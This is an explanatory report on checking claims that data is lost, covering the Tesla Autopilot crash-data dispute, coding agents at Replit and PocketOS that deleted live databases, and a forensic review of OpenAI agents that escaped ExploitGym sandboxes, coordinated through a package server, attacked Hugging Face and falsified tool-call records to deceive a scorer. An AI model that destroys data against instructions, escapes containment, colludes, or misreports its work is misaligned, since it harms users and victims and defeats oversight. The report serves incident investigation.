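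| Claim | What the plaintiffs and police were told | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| The data existed | The car never sent a complete snapshot | The car had created the snapshot and sent it |
| It was in a known place | Neither index number was on the servers | The files were on the servers |
| It cannot be read | The data was "corrupted" | Outside experts read the whole snapshot |
| A fault caused this | Nobody identified one | The car had unlinked its copy as part of a normal routine |
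| No other copy survives | Tesla had produced everything it had | Tesla held a copy throughout the lawsuit |

#### What the forensics proved, and the dispute over intent

The image and the server records establish where the data was and when, but not why Tesla failed to produce it. By the time of trial, Tesla accepted that it had held the snapshot from the start.

The plaintiffs argued that someone at Tesla had accessed the servers and tried to delete the snapshot after the system had indexed it properly. A manager on Tesla's Autopilot team gave this some support, testifying that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Adam Boumel, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told Thadani and Siddiqui that too much had gone wrong for it to be unintentional.

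Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot, because it showed that McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road. This argument has some support, since McGee acknowledged having a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away at his speed. But the same data let the plaintiffs argue that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him, so it doesn't show whether Tesla had a reason to hide it in 2019.

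A log of changes to the server's index would have been better evidence. If it showed that an employee's account had removed this snapshot's entry a week after Riso's first call, deliberate concealment would be hard to deny. A mistake would be far more likely if a clean-up program had removed the entry along with thousands of others on the same night. Testimony that someone "probably" deleted a copy is weaker and doesn't establish why they did it.

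In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request for judgment in their favour without a trial, or at least a ruling that the car was defective. She found insufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had tried to destroy any. She described Tesla's failure to produce the data as negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot. To get the penalties they wanted, the plaintiffs had to show bad faith, harm to their case, and that no lesser penalty would be enough. They had the data three months before trial, so they would have struggled to show harm even if they had proved bad faith. The order therefore means that the plaintiffs did not prove concealment, which is weaker than a finding that none took place.

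#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The verdict concerned the car and its warnings, not whether Tesla hid data, but the jurors heard a great deal about the data. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled that its handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that the handling showed Tesla knew the car was defective. Tesla also pointed out that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was never deleted or corrupted. This is a fair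 answer to the charge of destroying evidence, but it also means that calling the data "corrupted" had been wrong since 2019.

Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the plaintiffs filed their response in September (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

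Investigators may not be able to repeat this recovery. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that a similar extraction from a car that crashed today would fail. The memory card in the car's main computer may be another source. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on similar cases but not this one, said in a webinar covered by Insurance Journal that the card can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car, but that the format is proprietary and extracting the data is "super painful".

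### When a language model reports the loss

An AI agent that reports corrupted data may not have tried to read it, unlike the technician at the service centre, who had at least connected a computer and looked. A language model produces its account of a failure like any other text, by generating likely words from its input. The account may accurately summarise an error message from the storage system if the input contains one. But the model could also generate "the data is corrupted and unrecoverable" when the input contains only a user's worried question about a missing file, because those words are a plausible continuation.

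#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent admitted deleting the data and told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

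In the same conversation, the agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. It could report the deletion because the command was in its log. Whether a rollback would work depended on how Replit stored its backups, and the simplest way to find out was to try one. Investigators shouldn't trust an agent's technical claim more because it accurately confessed to something else. A user who had believed this agent and started rebuilding the database could also have lost the chance of a clean recovery.

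#### PocketOS, 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held live data, using the interface of Railway, the company's cloud provider.

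Railway later recovered the data. The belief that it was lost was reasonable, because the Railway interface used for the deletion carried it out immediately and gave customers no way to undo it. The same deletion made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, and Railway has since extended that period to deletions made through either route. A provider may be able to restore data that a customer can't, so only Railway could test the claim that no copy survived. Anyone in Crane's position should ask the provider at once to stop reusing the storage, before trying to establish what went wrong.

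Crane also published what he called the agent's "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and had neither checked this nor read Railway's documentation. This explanation deserves less weight than it was given by Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security and told ITPro that it was revealing. The agent wrote it after the event, in answer to a question about what it had done, and such a question invites an apology listing every precaution the agent had skipped.

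Parts of the confession can still be tested. If the transcript is complete and shows no request for Railway's documentation before the deletion, that part of the confession is probably true. No log can confirm "I guessed", because it describes a mental process that left no record of its own.

#### Research on models' reports about themselves

Models sometimes report actions they could not have taken. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code, in one case on its own laptop. In another conversation, it gave a number it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake, then claimed that the real prime was lost because it had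 closed the program that produced it.

The data described as lost in that last answer never existed. An investigator who began by looking for the number would waste time, whereas checking the tool-call log would show that no program had run. This is a good reason to check first whether the data ever existed.

A model's recorded reasoning is also an unreliable guide to the cause of its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both studies used models that are now old, so the rates for current ones may be quite different. An investigator still cannot tell from a report's fluency whether the model observed what it describes.

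#### How much weight the statement deserves

Suppose that an agent reports corruption in 90 percent of cases where a file is damaged, and in 30 percent of cases where it failed to open the file for another reason, such as a wrong password. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30 = 3. If one failed read in five involves damage, the agent's report raises the probability of damage from 20 percent to 43 percent. That is high enough to justify making a forensic image, but too low to justify telling a court that the data is corrupt.

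Once the investigator has the storage system's error message, the agent's statement that the data is corrupted or lost adds almost nothing, because the message is the only evidence the agent could have had. Treating the two as separate sources that agree would count the same evidence twice. Asking the agent again, or asking a second agent that read the first one's report, also adds almost nothing.

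### Checking the model's claim

The check uses three sources that don't depend on what the model wrote.

When an agent reports that data is corrupted or lost, the investigator checks the transcript for an earlier attempt to read the data and for the exact reply to that tool call, including any error code. If there was no attempt, the agent did not base its report on reading the storage. The reply should also appear in a log that the agent cannot write to, such as the storage service's own, because a harness can record or pass on a false result.

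Storage telemetry is the measurements and event records that a storage system keeps about itself. For a physical drive, the main source is the drive's health record. For a cloud volume, the telemetry includes failed requests, deletions and the key that authorised each one. Investigators can use these records to establish whether data that an AI agent reported as corrupted was actually deleted with the agent's own key.

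Investigators should try to read the data from an image or snapshot, using separate software run by a person or a fixed script under a different account. They should suspend the agent's access first, because an agent asked about missing data may try to help by running a repair, recreating the table or restoring an old backup, which could overwrite the evidence.

| Agent's tool reply | Storage telemetry | Separate read | Conclusion |
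|---|---|---|---|
| No read attempted | No errors | Succeeds | The data is intact and the agent's claim had no basis |
| "Permission denied" | Request refused | Succeeds under another account | The data is intact, but the agent lacked access |
| "Input/output error" | No errors | Succeeds | A temporary fault or a false tool reply; compare the harness's log with the service's |
| "Input/output error" | Errors at the same address | Fails at the same place | This copy is damaged; look for others |
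| "No such file" | Deletion with the agent's key | File absent, but present in an older snapshot | The agent's key was used to delete the file, and it is recoverable |
| "No such file" | No record that it ever existed | File absent | Possibly never created; check what the agent was told and whether the telemetry covers the whole period |

A file that opens without errors may still be a replacement, because an agent that has lost data may have filled the gap with invented records. Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had also produced a database full of fictional people. The investigator should compare the file's hash with one from before the incident or, if nobody recorded one, check a sample of its entries against an independent record.

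## Verifying agent transcripts after the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet through flaws in the same server, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its production servers and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own and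 announced this the next day.

### Whose records, and what they cover

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, reconstructed the timeline in hours from a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log did not show which model had driven the attack.

A fuller timeline, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that it used the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The figure is therefore not a count of actions on Hugging Face's servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 3,779 of the actions to 9 July, a day before the agents had working Hugging Face credentials, so most of those probably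 come from the sandbox.

OpenAI's technical report draws on the company's own infrastructure logs and transcripts, and explains how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from a storage account on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. This was only moderate evidence of a connection, because the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, and all three matches were very unlikely to be a coincidence.

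Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files once reassembled.

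An outside security firm worked without help from either company. It describes, in a sponsored SC Media article, two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. The firm listed 544 objects and retrieved 510.

| Investigation | Who wrote the records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own servers, and the agents on the outside sandbox | Activity inside OpenAI |
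| OpenAI | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI was investigating itself |
| Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI's systems, and the agents on the message board | OpenAI supplied all the data |
| The firm in SC Media | The agents, with upload times recorded by the firm | Covers under 9 of about 108 hours |

The firm's upload times are valuable because neither company controlled the clock that recorded them. They begin at 17:01 UTC on 11 July, 54 minutes after the first command that OpenAI lists as run on a Hugging Face server. The timing supports OpenAI's account of when the attack escalated, but the files came from only two repositories and don't show what else the agents did that evening.

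The investigators reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' recorded reasoning, and concluded that most wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts.

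An agent with either aim would search the same private datasets, so Hugging Face had little chance of using its logs to tell which aim an agent had. The agents' reasoning is better evidence, though a model's stated reasons can be incomplete. The reasoning also helps explain the tools described in the SC Media article, which were for copying cloud inventories and reading disk backups. These went far beyond what a search for test answers required, and the firm that found them could not explain them from the files alone. In the sample of 100, the classifier detected a general interest in credentials and infrastructure in 66 agents and opportunistic exploration in 44.

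### Tracing 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues first had to establish whether they had the right transcripts. On their first two visits to OpenAI, they worked with up to about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that helped in ways nobody thought to look for.

The investigators tested whether their set of transcripts was complete by drawing messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced 25 percent. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the set the investigators had been studying contained roughly 30 percent of the activity.

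For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, that contained both the name of the message board's folder and the prefix the agents put on their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

They then repeated the test with 100 random messages, leaving out file fragments. An AI model searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written each message.

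| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call | 93 |
| Identified the likely agent or its script, but not the moment of writing | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

(The detailed table in the appendix adds up to 101. It probably counts one message twice, because a message from a background script fits two of its categories.)

Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of it. The second figure is lower because some transcripts ended early and others lost recent entries when the agent's container restarted.

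The first estimate is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. By the sampling bound used earlier for missing log entries, one miss in 100 is compatible with up to about 4.7 percent of messages coming from agents outside the dataset, which just about supports "over 95 percent". Seven untraced tool calls are compatible with up to about 13 percent of the activity being absent, so the true capture rate could be as low as about 87 percent.

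A second method gave a similar result. Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents had lost 7.5 percent of their running time to container restarts, then lowered the figure to 3 or 4 percent because they thought the method overestimated the loss. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

The search could also produce false matches. The model was instructed to try creative methods if it failed at first, which encourages it to find something. This matters most for the six messages without a matching tool call, where the agent's name was part of the evidence. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported having impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 429 messages had a valid signature. However, Wijk and colleagues found that a name usually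 referred to the same agent.

A sample from the board would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. If the share was 95 percent and the transcripts captured 90 percent of that, investigators would have had transcripts of agents writing about 86 percent of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. Agents also exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues think these exchanges were a small minority of the communication, but their estimate depends on scans of the same transcripts.

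### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each tool call. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the exact times, so the investigators estimated them.

They looked for places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or by receiving a web server's reply. These work like the time anchors used to correct a wrong clock. For an entry between two anchors, the estimated time is

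t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × k / n

where t₁ and t₂ are the anchor times, n is the number of steps from the first anchor to the second, and k is the number of steps from the first anchor to the entry. Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00:00 and again at 10:10:00, 20 steps later. The estimate for the fifth step is 10:02:30. But the formula assumes that all steps take equally long. If the third was a command that ran for eight minutes, the fifth happened at about 10:08:25, and the estimate is almost six minutes early.

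Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of predictions were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had a close neighbour. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript, or in a long stretch without known times, could be wrong by hours.

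The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 tool calls. Ten were anchors, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten were estimates between anchors, which were accurate to within a few minutes. Because OpenAI supplied the exact times separately, this test could expose errors that the transcripts could not. But the sample was small, and ten good estimates out of ten are compatible with as many as 26 percent of such estimates being off by more than a few minutes.

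OpenAI's report, which Wijk and colleagues had not seen before publication, allows another comparison.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| An agent reads files from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

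The agreement is encouraging, but the two columns may not be fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from timelines the companies had already published. For the first event, Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

OpenAI dates the first entry of this kind to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the message board's first message to about 23:00. The two accounts are probably compatible. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that started the board spent seven hours creating test folders before it used one to ask for help, so OpenAI may have counted the first test folder as a message.

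Errors of a few minutes in reconstructed times hardly affect an hourly activity chart, but they matter more when investigators want to know which of two agents discovered something first. In one case, the reconstructed time dated a falsified record to before the message board existed, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the time, the transcript order or the classification was wrong.

### Falsified records and the missing middle

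More than 7 percent of the transcripts, 96 in all, contained falsified tool-call records. Wijk and colleagues describe every case they found as an obvious, small-scale test. They think the true number is higher because their classifier missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, though OpenAI wasn't using one. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) presents this as agents covering their tracks, which suggests a broader intended audience than the researchers found.

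An investigator who finds crude forgeries has to consider whether more skillful ones went unnoticed. Wijk and colleagues doubt it. They see a large gap between the tests they found and tampering that removes all evidence of itself, and if agents had attempted anything that ambitious, "we would expect to see some intermediate severity cases". They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they concede that sufficiently successful tampering might be undetectable from a transcript and that they can't rule out having missed some.

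The investigators' argument is reasonable for the period they studied. The agents improved their methods in visible steps and told one another about the results, so a major advance would probably have left failed attempts and messages behind. The falsification they did find also required preparations that stayed visible in the transcript.

Finding no intermediate cases is stronger evidence against extensive hidden tampering when the investigator would have been more likely to notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator initially puts the probability of such tampering at 10 percent. If the investigator had a 90 percent chance of noticing the intermediate cases it would have left, finding none lowers the probability to about 1 percent. If the chance was only 50 percent, the probability falls to about 5 percent.

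There are reasons to doubt the higher detection rate. The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified records entirely, and the later, dedicated search missed known examples. They did not search the message board thoroughly for claims of success. Container restarts caused much of the missing activity, and some agents had hoped to use restarts to erase parts of their own record. The researchers found no sign that any agent caused a restart for this purpose, but a successful attempt could have removed the evidence.

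Records that the agents could not change would be better evidence. For commands sent to Hugging Face, investigators could check that each command in the transcripts appears in the company's server logs, and that each command the logs attribute to the agents appears in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a comparison. For commands that stayed inside OpenAI, investigators would need a log written outside the agents' reach, preferably a signed one.

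The days after 13 July are a bigger concern. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster running Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted message board entries before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think such tampering is unlikely, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators had no transcripts from those last days, when the agents had the most power over the records.

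OpenAI also affected the evidence when it wiped and reinstalled the worker machines it knew the agents had compromised. Its report does not say whether it made forensic images first. An earlier message board may be easier to recover. OpenAI told the investigators that moving to a new Artifactory server on 6 July had erased all the board's messages, but its report mentions that it preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if the new server started empty, in which case the old messages may still exist on the preserved storage.

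### OpenAI's statement about its logs

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published reports on 26 August, and the reports appear to contradict each other about the logs. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs "in our actual transcripts", meaning those OpenAI had given them.

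The two statements are compatible if OpenAI's graders and monitors used a different log. The graders may well have used one, since OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts. OpenAI may also have meant that no agent rewrote an entry after it reached the main log, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of this. Agents did edit some log files inside their own containers, but a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts, so the edits did not affect the transcripts.

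However, if the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, OpenAI's statement is wrong for at least 96 of them. Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI used a scoring model, it read transcripts like theirs, which makes the conflict hard to dismiss. The words "that we observed" don't fully explain the conflict either, because OpenAI had received a draft with the finding a week before publication.

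OpenAI could settle the matter by naming the log its monitors read and providing the entries for the 96 transcripts. If that log contains the commands that actually ran, comparing it with all 1,300 transcripts would also show how much falsification the investigators missed.

### An AI model as forensic analyst

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each had been only one million tokens long, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

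GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Wijk and colleagues used as their analyst, had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading transcripts full of cooperation between agents might make the model more inclined to protect those agents.

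Ordinary mistakes were a more immediate problem. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

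The counts also depended on how the researchers defined the behaviour. At least 20 percent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under the final definition, but earlier, looser definitions gave about 50 percent. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 results, but only three to six were real. People could check those 10 results by hand, but not the thousands of classifications behind the charts.

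Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial models, whose safety filters blocked them because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues encountered similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters. Before an incident occurs, security teams should arrange access to a model that won't block attack logs.

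Using an analyst model from another developer would reduce the risk that it protects copies of itself, but it could still make mistakes. Investigators can measure how often it misses falsified records by planting some in copies of genuine transcripts and counting how many it finds, much as Dai and colleagues did in their *Hearsay* experiment. If it found 60 of 100 planted records, investigators with a count of 96 affected transcripts could estimate the true number at about 160, provided the planted records were as hard to detect as the real ones. Wijk and colleagues report no such test for their search.

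### Access and the critics

Critics objected more to OpenAI's control over the analysis than to the analysis itself. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had set the terms of the review, limited it to roughly the week of the breach and allowed investigators only a few days on site. Gizmodo made a similar complaint and called AI companies as much of a black box as their models. It described the review period, not quite accurately, as the week after the agents gained access to Hugging Face. The investigators mainly studied 7 to 13 July, and the agents first read files from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

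The restriction on dates was the most damaging because it excluded the period when OpenAI's own infrastructure was compromised, which is when tampering with the records would have been easiest. OpenAI and the investigators also jointly defined the seven questions in scope, and the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's security measures or its own investigation.

OpenAI supplied all the data, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind most of the attack, which ruled out replay. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

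OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the authors paraphrased others. Redwood Research published the same terms on its site. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. This is useful assurance about the conclusions, but it doesn't let outsiders repeat the analysis.

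Wijk and colleagues describe their access more favourably than the critics do. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice. It also raised their rate limit for the analysis tenfold and let them question nine of its researchers at some length. They accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, and they thought the arrangement set an excellent precedent.

The authors also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that the risk of discouraging future cooperation influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

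The sequence of visits supports both sides. OpenAI widened the investigators' access, and its simple search rule for the final dataset was much easier to check than its first selection. But the investigators discovered the falsified records only on the third visit. A report based on the two days originally planned would have missed them and relied on transcripts covering about 30 percent of the activity.

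### Investigations from public traces

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers with no access to OpenAI, has found other incidents. The September article in Fortune was about agents that had posted messages on an obscure German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the collective had identified more websites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions.

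The security firm Asymmetric Security examined related activity between March and September, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) describes the firm's 48-hour investigation, which used only public data, including web archives, reports from a website-scanning service and a preserved copy of a wiki page that an administrator had deleted. The agents had apparently been looking for public health and other statistics. When they could not retrieve the statistics directly, they used public web services to fetch pages, and some of those services kept publicly readable records.

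These records were independent of OpenAI, but they often contained only the request. The researchers found attempts to obtain configuration files from a climate-data site and extra rows from a US education database, but no evidence that either succeeded. Agents did retrieve data from a test version of an Australian government health site, though as far as the researchers know, that data was already public.

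The investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data, because the records left by some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible. The target websites' own server logs might show what the sites sent back. But by the time the investigation appeared on 1 October, any site that keeps its logs for 90 days would have deleted everything from before July, including records of the requests to the climate-data site and the education database.
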